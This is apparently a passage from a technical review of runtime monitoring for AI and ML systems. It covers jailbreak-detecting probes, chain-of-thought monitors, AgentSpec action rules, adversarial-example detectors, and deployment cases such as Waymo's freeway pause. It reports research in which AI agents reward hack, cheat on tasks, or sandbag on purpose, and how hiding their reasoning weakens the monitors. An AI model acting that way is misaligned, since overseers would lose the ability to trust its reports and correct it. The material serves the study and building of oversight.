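| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by an AI model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Averaging failed almost completely on long prompts, as expected from the arithmetic. The window probe, which also weights tokens by how relevant they seem, fixed this but raised a few more false alarms. A more sensitive design caught every attack in long prompts but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

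Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold using a weighted error in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, since attacks are rare. The window probe's weighted error was 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.0%, but the probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper. They also combined the two, and used the probe's verdict when its score was clearly high or low and the language model's otherwise. When the language model handled 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

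Unlike the second stage of Anthropic's monitor for its programming agent, the language model here also receives cases that the probe would narrowly have passed, so it can catch some that the probe would have missed as well as remove false alarms.

Google has put probes like these into Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Their test set contains attacks and harmless prompts but no accidents. The monitor raises a flag that can trigger a countermeasure, but the paper doesn't specify the countermeasure or define a safe state.

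### Monitoring of written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, which researchers call a chain of thought. A second model can read these steps and score them for signs of misbehaviour. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this works because misbehaving models often state what they are doing. It also warns that the method may stop working. For example, rewarding short reasoning may train a model to leave out steps that a monitor needs, and a model might learn that it is being watched.

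METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT to measure how well such monitors work. It contains 10,919 records of agents doing software and research tasks, 2,690 of which people reviewed. METR was looking for reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's author didn't intend, and sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The monitor reads each record in chunks, with the first five messages attached to each chunk for context, and gives a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

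METR chose a 5% false-positive rate because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. The base-rate problem applies here too. If 1% of runs involved reward hacking, only about 15% of the monitor's flags would be correct.

METR's data are better for reward hacking than for sandbagging. It found 103 cases of models reward hacking without being told to, which is a realistic but small sample. It found no natural cases of serious sandbagging, so it instructed a model to sandbag and had another model delete the references to those instructions. METR suspects that a model deliberately hiding its intentions would be much harder to catch.

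#### How much the reasoning contributes

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (*Terminal Wrench*, 2026) measured how much worse a monitor is at detecting cheating when it can't read the agent's reasoning. They collected 3,632 runs in which agents cheated on computer tasks and 2,352 honest runs, then gave a GPT-5.4 monitor three versions of each cheating run.

| What the monitor read | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
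|---|---|---|
| Actions and original reasoning | 82% | 0.97 |
| Actions and reasoning with mentions of cheating reworded | 62% | 0.95 |
| Actions only | 44% | 0.92 |

The AUROC again hardly changes, even though the detection rate falls by almost half. The first row is probably too favourable, because the researchers had told the agents to cheat and the original text still refers to that instruction. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) found in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that a classifier that only counts words can pick out these runs from their first two actions, with an AUROC of about 0.97.

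METR, by contrast, found that hiding the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, perhaps because cheating leaves traces in the code, but mattered more for sandbagging. However, METR had only a few reward hacking runs with visible reasoning, while Bercovich and colleagues had thousands of runs but had prompted the cheating. Neither dataset is enough to establish how much the reasoning would help in detecting unprompted cheating.

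Reading everything with a large model is also expensive. Belenky and colleagues estimate that one GPT-5.4 judgement costs about one US cent for a run of 10,000 tokens, or $10,000 a day for a million runs a day. They trained a small network on a laptop to do the same job for roughly a ten-thousandth of the price. Both costs are rough estimates. On runs with the mentions of cheating reworded or removed, the small network caught 83% at a 5% false alarm rate, against 71% for the large model. But it depended even more heavily on the reasoning text. When the researchers removed that text, the small network's detection rate fell to 9%, and a version trained without it reached only 23%.

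A monitor with access to a model's reasoning may not find the information it needs there. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that even readable and faithful reasoning helps only if a monitor can use it to detect harmful behaviour. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models with a reward that favoured something other than the stated task. The models learned to pursue the reward, and the monitors' biggest failures were missed cases. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the researchers' two scores by an average of only 0.09 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained information that predicted the behaviour.

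None of these tests includes an outside attacker. They don't cover ordinary accidents either, because the agent is either pursuing a goal its user didn't set or has been told to pretend that it is. METR's monitors flag finished runs for a person to review, so they can't put the agent into a safe state or block its actions.

### Rules for an agent's actions

Designers can also skip the question of what the model is thinking and restrict what it may do. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small programming language for such rules. Each rule has three working parts:

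1. Trigger: an event that starts the check, such as an agent preparing a bank transfer.
2. Check: one or more conditions, all of which must hold. For the transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member.
3. Enforce: what happens next. The system can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out an action chosen in advance, or tell the agent which rule it has broken and let it plan again.

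The software checks the rules before the action runs. This takes about 3 milliseconds for a programming agent whose tasks last 25 seconds on average, and about 1 millisecond for a simulated household robot. Unlike a classifier, a rule always produces the same result from the same facts, and a person can read it to see why it fired.

Wang and colleagues tested the programming agent on 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. They report stopping over 90% of unsafe executions. The agent wrote a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% after excluding two categories in which none of the agent's 58 programs did the risky thing, so there was nothing to flag. The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they could do no harm, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

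With the rules, the household robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories. Without them, its completion rate for hazardous tasks was highest for those that break things, at 79%. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%.

These results depend on someone having already described the risks. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the risk descriptions in the test collections, so the tests mainly show that the rules can express and enforce known risks. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the cases and tested those rules on the rest. The generated rules caught 87% of the risky programs. Some rules failed because they protected only the files named in the examples, and one rule for the robot banned all pouring, including harmless tasks such as watering a plant.

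The rules can specify responses other than blocking an action, which matters in the driving tests. A handwritten rule responds to a vehicle less than 10 metres ahead by changing the distances at which the car follows, yields and overtakes. The rule that o1 wrote stops the car suddenly when an obstacle is within 5 metres. At the braking rate used earlier, 5 m/s², a car can stop in that distance only if travelling at about 25 km/h or less.

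The robot's rules stop it mid-task, which may leave it in an awkward position. In one test, the task is to fill a mug and pour the water over a laptop. The rule stops the robot just before it pours, when it is standing beside the laptop with a full mug. AgentSpec lets a designer add a recovery action, such as emptying the mug into a sink, but it doesn't require one or check that it works. Simplex, by contrast, starts from a trusted controller that can always bring the system back to a safe state.

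The tests cover accidents and misuse. The driving cases involve collisions and broken traffic laws, while the programming cases start from instructions to do something harmful. Nobody in these experiments tried to get around the rules.

### When every step passes

The mug example also shows how a series of acceptable steps can end badly. Finding, filling and carrying a mug are all harmless. Pouring can be harmless too, for example over a houseplant, so a monitor that receives only the command "pour" can't distinguish a safe pour from a harmful one.

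Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing* that an agent's failures often come from the way its planner, memory and tools work together, even if each part is sound. An agent allowed to make payments of up to £500 without approval could, for instance, pay the same supplier £450 thirty times and spend £13,500 without breaking the rule. A limit on the running total would prevent this. AgentSpec can enforce such a limit because its conditions can refer to the agent's history, but only if someone thinks to include it.

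Small risks also add up over many steps. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of an error, about 39% of runs will contain at least one. Making the monitor stricter at every step isn't a simple fix, because false alarms add up in the same way.

Detection is also harder when intent emerges gradually. In the Gemini experiment, the window probe missed attacks spread over a conversation about three times as often as short ones. Even a whole trajectory may not be enough to detect sandbagging. METR points out that sandbagging can look like the honest work of a weaker model, so detecting it might require comparing an agent's results across many tasks.

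A monitor can also try to predict how a trajectory will end. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) distinguishes monitors that look for forbidden words or patterns, those that enforce rules about meaning and order, and those that make predictions. One system it describes, Pro2Guard, represents an agent's behaviour as a set of states with a probability for each move between them, and calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state. If 30% of earlier runs in which a robot stood with a full mug beside a laptop had ended in a spill, a monitor with a 20% threshold would intervene before the robot planned to pour, but it would also interrupt the 70% of runs that would have ended without a spill.

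### Sequential monitoring

Some problems can't be detected from any one trajectory, such as a gradual rise in a model's error rate from 5% to 15% as its users or their questions change. If an operator tests for a rise every week, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, assuming the weeks are independent.

Sequential monitoring avoids this by accumulating evidence in a running score. In a simple version, the score starts at 1. Each checked answer multiplies it by how much more likely that result would be at a 15% error rate than at 5%:

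wrong answer: multiply by 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3

right answer: multiply by 0.85 ÷ 0.95 = 0.895

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. A theorem in probability then guarantees that the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the operator keeps watching. If the error rate has risen to 15%, the score will typically reach 20 after about 45 checked answers.

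*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) applied this kind of reasoning to deployed models. Its method is meant to warn of changes that make a model noticeably worse and ignore other changes, without the false alarm rate growing as monitoring continues. In the earlier experiments with brightened photographs, for instance, this method would react only to the extra errors, whereas a detector of unfamiliar inputs would react to the brightness itself. The method needs the correct answers for at least some cases, but they can arrive late.

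*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer expensive human labels because it adds labels from an automatic labeller. It uses a small set of human labels to correct for the labeller's mistakes. Suppose the automatic labels put a model's error rate at 8% on 10,000 answers. On 200 answers that people have also checked, the automatic labels give 9%, but the true rate is 11%. The method adds this two-point difference to the 8%, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 10%. The 200 checked answers alone would give a margin of error of more than four points either way. Using the larger set as well can narrow that margin considerably if the labeller is usually right.

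The alarm rule compares two cautious estimates:

raise an alarm if L > U + ε

L is a lower bound on the model's average risk since release, U is an upper bound on its normal risk, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. If U is 6% and ε is two percentage points, the alarm sounds once L passes 8%. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the risk stays within the tolerated range, the chance of a false alarm is no higher than a level the operator chooses in advance. The guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones, but the checked answers must be a fair sample of the model's answers.

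The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many harmful changes the monitor will miss or how long it will take to notice one, which a functional safety engineer with a one-second deadline would need to know. It also concerns an average error rate, so the method suits gradual deterioration much better than rare attacks. If an AI service answers a million requests a day and 100 of them are successful attacks, the error rate rises by a hundredth of a percentage point, far too little to trigger the alarm.

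Similar methods now exist for language models, and some watch a stream of signals within a single answer. Banerjee and Raju (2026) object in *CENTRY* that such monitors report when risk has crossed a threshold but not whether the data, the hardware or the model is the cause. An operator may then have to find the cause before deciding whether to retrain the model, restore an earlier version or take the service offline.

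## Whether one monitor can serve both safety and security

The cause of a problem makes little difference to the part of a monitor that stops the system. A car heading for a wall should brake whether its planning software has a bug or somebody has tampered with it. The cause matters much more to the part that detects the problem. If it made no difference there either, one monitor could protect against both faults and attacks, and the safety and security professions would be duplicating each other's work.

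### What a monitor can enforce by halting a system

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a system's steps and halt it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has no information about the future, or about what the system would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

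1. Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone, not on a comparison with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Logicians call this kind of rule a safety property, which roughly means that some specified bad thing must never happen. Many security rules are also safety properties, despite the name.

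For example, a monitor can enforce the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program if the program tries to send a message.

A monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever. However long someone has waited, access might come at the next step, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. It also cannot enforce a ban on leaking secrets, because it observes only the run that took place. When a program answers "no" to a question, whether that reveals anything about a secret depends on whether the program would have answered differently had the secret been different.

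Adding a deadline to a rule doesn't always let a monitor enforce it by halting the program. If nobody may wait more than ten seconds, the monitor can detect exactly when the rule is broken, but time keeps passing after the program halts. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. The distinction matters for physical systems, because a car can keep moving after its computer halts. A functional safety monitor therefore usually needs a recovery action, such as switching to the trusted controller in Simplex. Monitors that can insert actions can enforce some rules that a halting monitor can't.

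Schneider saw no obstacle to using the same mechanisms in safety-critical systems. They are also easy to combine, since several monitors running together enforce all of their rules if each one can halt the system. In this sense, safety and security can share an enforcement mechanism.

The theory assumes that the monitor can recognise the events its rules mention. Schneider warned that the rule about messages works only if the designer has identified every way the program can send one. That is difficult but possible for software commands. For an event such as "a pedestrian is in the road" or "the user wants help with a weapon", the monitor usually needs a learned model, which will make mistakes.

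### Random errors and chosen inputs

Safety engineers can often estimate how many mistakes a monitor will make by testing it on a representative sample. The estimate tolerates some change in conditions. If no hazardous input becomes more than k times as common among hazards as it was in the test, then

miss rate in use ≤ k × miss rate in the test

If a monitor missed 1% of hazards in testing and a change in the weather makes some of them up to five times as common, it will miss at most 5%. An attacker can make a missed input millions of times as common by submitting it every time. Multiplying the 1% by that factor gives a limit above 100%, so the test result no longer limits how often the monitor can miss.

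Finding such an input may not take long. If a monitor misses one in 10,000 random variations of an attack, someone who tries 30,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. Attackers who can study the model usually search much more efficiently than this.

A monitor that attackers can defeat may still prevent many accidents, and Qi and colleagues recommend judging its performance on safety and security separately. They cite experiments in which a defence that attackers had bypassed still made image classifiers more robust to ordinary image corruption. They also acknowledge a grey area between safety and security, since some people feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun.

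### Detecting an attack and resisting it

Researchers often study attacks using adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, and a typical attacker may change each one by up to 8, which is hard for a person to see. Making a network classify these images correctly has proved difficult, so many researchers have tried the seemingly easier task of detecting and rejecting them.

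Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a detector is robust to changes of size ε. This means that it accepts the original image and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε of the original. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2 and never needs to reject an image:

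1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that label.
3. If there isn't one, guess.

For example, suppose ε is 8 levels and an attacker has changed an image by at most 4. The original is then within 4 levels of the altered image, so the search in step 2 will find at least one acceptable image. Any image it finds is within 4 levels of the altered one, so it is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the answer is correct.

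The argument comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three but correct only one. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, although this detector may reject more ordinary images.

The result can be used to check whether published claims are plausible. Tramèr converted the reported performance of 14 detectors into the classifiers they implied, and 12 of those classifiers would have been far better than any in existence. For example, the reported results of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance detector implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy on images changed by up to 10 levels, when the best known classifier reached 59%. Most of the papers had tested their detectors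 only on fixed attacks, not on attackers who adapted to the detector, and other researchers later broke many of the defences.

Results for detectors with mathematically proven robustness fit the theorem well. The best classifier with proven robustness was correct on 39% of images at 4 levels, which implies that a detector can achieve 39% at 8 levels. An actual detector achieved 37%.

#### What the reduction leaves open

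The search in step 2 is impractical. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to nine values within 4 levels of its original, so there are up to 10^2,931 images to check. Nobody knows an efficient way to search them all, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector. Tramèr argues that unlimited computing at the time of use probably wouldn't solve the problem, because existing evidence suggests that training data limits robustness more than computing does. If he is wrong, some of the 12 claims could be less surprising than they look.

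The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two changes of 4 levels can never add up to more than 8. The usual way of measuring adversarial patches, such as a sticker on a road sign, lacks this property. The theorem does not cover unfamiliar objects or jailbreaks that rewrite a request completely, since neither has to be a small change to an ordinary input.

### Tests of one monitor on both problems

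*SafeML*, by Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, proposed a single monitor for safety and security. It stores the statistical distribution of the training data for each category, collects a batch of live inputs, and measures how far their distribution is from the stored one. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. If half of the requests in training were shorter than 500 bytes but only 20% of recent ones are, the gap at that point is 0.3. The system continues if the distance is small, collects more data if it is intermediate, and hands over to a person or another controller if it is large.

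The researchers tried to estimate a classifier's accuracy from these distances. On one artificial dataset, the estimates for four classifiers were within nine percentage points of their worst accuracy across ten rounds of testing. The worst accuracy of a fifth, simpler classifier was 51%, but estimates from the five distance measures ranged from 76% to 99%. Overestimates are dangerous because the system would keep operating when it should hand over control.

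For security, Aslansefat and colleagues used recordings of simulated network traffic that included attempts to overwhelm a server. The distances changed noticeably as the traffic moved from one kind of attack to another, but one kind had too few records to show up in a window of 1,500. A single malicious record can move the cumulative curve by at most 1/1,500, or about 0.0007. Random variation can produce a distance of about 0.035, so roughly 50 records would have to change before the difference stood out. The method is better suited to detecting floods of traffic than a single well-aimed request. The attacks were also recorded in advance, so nobody was trying to keep the distribution looking normal, for example by padding malicious requests to the usual length.

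*Keep your Distance* (2022) points out that SafeML came without a threshold and proposes a way to choose both the threshold and the sample size. According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), the German standard DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML, but tuning the threshold is still a challenge.

#### Out-of-distribution detectors under attack

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, ran a more direct test. They took 16 detectors designed for out-of-distribution (OOD) images and measured how well each separated adversarial images from ordinary ones. The attacks include:

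- FGSM, which changes the image in one step, in the direction that most increases the network's error.
- PGD, which takes many smaller steps of this kind.
- DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.

The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors, where 50% is no better than chance.

| Detector | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, ImageNet | FGSM, ImageNet | DeepFool, ImageNet |
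|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 44% | 4% | 70% | 61% |
| Energy | 40% | 0.1% | 74% | 64% |
| SCALE | 35% | 0.2% | 66% | 58% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84% | 99.95% | 53% | 49% |

An AUROC near zero means that the detector nearly always rated the attacked image as more normal than the ordinary one. This is probably because PGD keeps altering the image after the network's answer has changed, until the network is very confident in the wrong category. Reversing the score would catch these images, but it would also reject the ordinary images that the network is most confident about, and an attacker could evade it by stopping PGD earlier.

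Lorenz and colleagues conclude that detectors do well on natural shifts or on adversarial ones, "but rarely both". In their test on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance detected PGD attacks almost perfectly but did no better than chance against DeepFool. These attacks targeted only the classifier. A monitor used for security would also have to handle attacks on the detector itself, which the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) treats as a separate problem.

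Some researchers object that an OOD detector shouldn't flag these images. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) argues that a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, and so is in distribution. The detectors in its tests mostly accepted images altered by a single level. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also criticises earlier work for treating adversarial images as OOD. This definition is reasonable, but a detector that follows it leaves the user with a wrong answer. If the monitor's job is to find inputs that the network gets wrong, which is the original meaning of out-of-model-scope, the altered picture should trigger it.

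#### A method that works better on attacks than on ordinary errors

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a monitor that makes six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or a slight blur, and checks whether the network's answer stays the same. On unaltered images, the monitor was worse than maximum softmax probability at finding wrong answers in every family of networks they tested. In one large group of networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it used 8 to 15 times as much computation.

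The result was the opposite for PGD attacks of up to 2 levels. The consistency check separated attacked images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax. A security specialist would therefore have good reason to try the consistency check, even though an engineer choosing a monitor for ordinary errors would sensibly reject it.

An attacker who accounted for the monitor could evade it by looking for wrong answers that stayed stable. But far fewer of these attacks fooled the network, so the monitor still made attacking harder, even though it no longer detected the attacks that worked.

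#### Faults and attacks on the same hardware monitor

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) presents a hardware monitor for AI on small devices. The monitor takes eight simple measurements, including the image's average brightness, the largest value in one internal layer and the network's confidence, and flags the result if any of them falls outside the usual range for the predicted category. Sateesan and Dushku tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with several kinds of problem, at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

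| Input or fault | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 1.0% |
| Ordinary images, network damaged enough to lose accuracy | 88.1% |
| Photographs of house numbers (unfamiliar images) | 13.6% |
| Successful PGD attacks | 16.1% |
| Successful FGSM attacks | 1.3% |

The damage came from flipping random bits in the network's stored weights. Of 18 damaged networks, eight lost almost no accuracy, and the monitor flagged their results no more often than an undamaged network's. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy. All 18 came from three random sequences of bit flips, so the 88.1% average is less certain than it appears.

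Bits in memory can flip because of a hardware fault or a deliberate attack. The monitor can respond to the effect without identifying the cause, so this is a good case for using one monitor for both safety and security. But the test used random flips, and an attacker might choose flips that cause errors while keeping all eight measurements in range.

Damaged weights also affect every later image, which gives the monitor many chances to notice. Sateesan and Dushku raise an alarm when at least two of the last three results are flagged. If p is the chance of a flag and the flags are independent, the chance of an alarm is

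3p²(1 − p) + p³

This gives an alarm probability of about 0.03% for any three images from a healthy network, 5% for house numbers and 74% for the harmful fault that was hardest to detect. A steady stream of unfamiliar images would therefore set off the alarm before long, but the monitor has only one chance to detect a single adversarial image.

### When the attacker wants the monitor to react

A monitor that can halt a system also gives attackers a way to disrupt its service. In Schneider's theory, extra halting never violates a safety property, so a monitor that halts the system immediately and permanently satisfies every safety property but makes the system useless. A monitor that works by halting the system can't protect its continued availability, which is not a safety property in this sense.

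Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for opportunities of this kind in three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. The attacker could only place or move ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or another car. The researchers found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

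One flaw came from a safety margin in Apollo's planner, which adds 0.4 m to the edge of every stationary obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if less than 2.11 m, the width of the car, remains. If a lane is 2.8 m wide and someone leaves a box just outside each edge, the planner subtracts 0.4 m on both sides, which leaves 2.0 m, and the car stops in front of an empty lane. This rule is part of the planner, not a separate monitor, but it also compares a measurement with a threshold and stops the car based on the result.

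Cars can also stop needlessly when nobody is attacking them. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. An attacker, however, can choose where the car stops, such as at a motorway exit or outside a fire station. The attacker may also deceive the sensors directly. *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020) notes that false laser signals can make a car perform an emergency stop or prevent it from moving.

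Raising the threshold would hinder the attacker but allow more real collisions. Slowing the car to 10 km/h instead of stopping it may be a better compromise. The car could then pass the boxes and still brake to a halt in about 0.8 m, plus the distance it covers while reacting. The attacker would cause a short delay but would not block the road.

Security responses can also cause accidents. A security team that finds an intruder in a controller will normally want to disconnect the controller, which may be disastrous if it is steering a car or keeping a robot upright. Disconnecting it is safe only if something else can take over.

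### Joint engineering

Engineers can look for conflicts like these before they build anything. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a method that starts from the safety goals in an ordinary hazard analysis. For each goal and each type of attack, engineers write down how the attack might violate the goal, which protective measure should respond, and what would count as success or failure in a test. In one example, a self-driving car approaches roadworks and has to hand control back to its driver. An attacker shuts down the warning service by flooding one of the car's computers with messages. Traditional hazard analysis might cover a failure of the warning service, but not an attacker causing that failure just before the roadworks.

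Qi and colleagues argue for joint work on safety and security in general, because a security failure is often the first step towards a safety failure, so a system that can't resist attack may not be safe. Their main precedent is nuclear energy, where treaties, information sharing and law developed separately for accidents and malicious acts. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more. Research funding can reinforce the division, as when a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries.

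Several standards now connect the two fields. IEC TR 63069, a technical report from 2019, gives guidance on using the functional safety standard IEC 61508 together with the industrial security standard IEC 62443. In the car industry, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between their functional safety and cybersecurity teams. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, includes physical harm among the kinds of damage engineers assess for each threat. Under these standards, the two teams coordinate their work but keep their own methods.

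According to BSI, a joint working group from an AI committee and a functional safety committee is writing the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series for AI. BSI doesn't mention a cybersecurity committee in its entry on the series. The planned series includes general remarks on security threats, which may prompt a safety engineer to ask about attackers but are unlikely to specify how hard a tester should try to defeat a monitor.

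### Separate detectors and a shared response

The tests above favour separate detectors, because a single score usually sacrifices performance on one problem to gain it on the other. But none of them compared a combined monitor with two specialised ones in a deployed system, so the choice still depends partly on engineering judgement.

Maintenance is another reason to keep safety and security monitors separate. Engineers want a safety monitor to be small and rarely change, because they have to verify it thoroughly and may need new approval after a change. Security monitors need frequent updates as attackers find new methods. If both functions share code, either the safety evidence goes out of date with every update or the security updates have to wait. A shared detector also lets an intruder attack both functions at once.

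Using separate detectors for safety and security increases false alarms. If two monitors each stop the system for 1% of harmless inputs, and their mistakes don't overlap, together they stop it for 2%. So it makes sense to share a detector when a fault and an attack leave the same evidence, as may happen with damaged weights. *S3A* (2012), which adapts the Simplex architecture to detect intrusions, offers another example. Engine and brake controllers must meet strict deadlines, so their timing is very regular. If a braking routine that always takes 2.0 milliseconds takes 2.3, something is wrong, whether the cause is a fault or an intruder's code.

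The case for sharing the response is stronger. If two monitors can each act on the same car, one may cut off a controller that the other needs for braking. A single trusted component could take requests from both and respond in a sequence fixed in advance. For instance, if the security monitor reports that someone has taken over the planning software, the component would first switch to the trusted controller, then bring the car to a controlled stop, and finally disconnect the planner. The component would have to be isolated from the software it controls, as Schneider requires of any enforcement mechanism, and protected from false requests, since anyone who could forge a message from either monitor could stop the car.

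## Reports from systems in use

Reports from systems in use cover what people do after an alert as well as the alert itself. In experiments, researchers choose the cases and usually stop once the monitor has raised a flag. Most of the reports come from the companies that run the systems, and regulators, customers and invited investigators add some details.

### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department acted because three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely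 shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, where officers hold back traffic. The department called the new incidents an imminent hazard to public safety because similar ones in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps.

Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The cars kept running on ordinary streets.

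The case shows how hard it can be to monitor an operational design domain (ODD). A car can easily check whether it is on a freeway, but a closure that began an hour ago may be marked only by cones, signs and parked trucks, which the car has to interpret. If the car fails to recognise them, it needs a better detector, but if it recognises them and drives in anyway, the fault is in the planning software.

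The regulator restricted freeway driving, which is easy to check. Like a very strict threshold, this removes the risk from freeway closures but also stops every ordinary freeway trip. City streets have roadworks too, but they are more dangerous on freeways because cars travel faster. At the braking rate used earlier, 5 m/s², a car needs about 85 m to stop from 105 km/h and about 12 m from 40 km/h.

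Three cars in a road closure aren't enough to calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures Waymo's cars encountered. The rate would be 10% if they had encountered 30, but 0.01% if they had encountered 30,000. Crash rates are easier to calculate because Waymo counts miles, and it reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. A fleet can have a good average record and still repeat one dangerous mistake, so functional safety engineers assess each hazard separately.

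### A sepsis model at a Michigan hospital

Hospitals can often check a model's predictions later, because the patient's record eventually shows what was wrong with the patient. In one well-documented case, the model estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model comes from Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the threshold they studied, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 843 of them with sepsis. This gives:

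detection rate = 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%

false alarm rate = 6,128 ÷ 35,903 = 17%

Only 12% of the alerts were right. The AUROC was 0.63, well below what the developer had reported. The study covers one hospital, and another might get different results.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the committee overseeing AI at the same hospital had the model turned off in April 2020. Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients, and a fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as reliably. This concept drift produced many spurious alerts. Leaving the model off was a reasonable safe state because staff could go back to their usual ways of spotting sepsis.

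The 67% miss rate was discovered only because researchers went through the records. People notice when a model raises too many alerts because the alerts interrupt their work, but missed patients cause no such interruption.

### Patterns across many conversations

A company that runs a chatbot has far more conversations than its staff can read, and users expect privacy. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns without having people read individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*:

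1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic or the task the user wanted done.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A language model names and describes each group, leaving out private details.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy for analysts to explore.

Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy on artificial conversations whose topics were known. Anthropic has used it to find groups of accounts working together, including a network that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although the individual conversations looked harmless. The company also uses Clio to check what kinds of harmless conversation its safeguard classifiers flag and what kinds of harmful conversation they miss.

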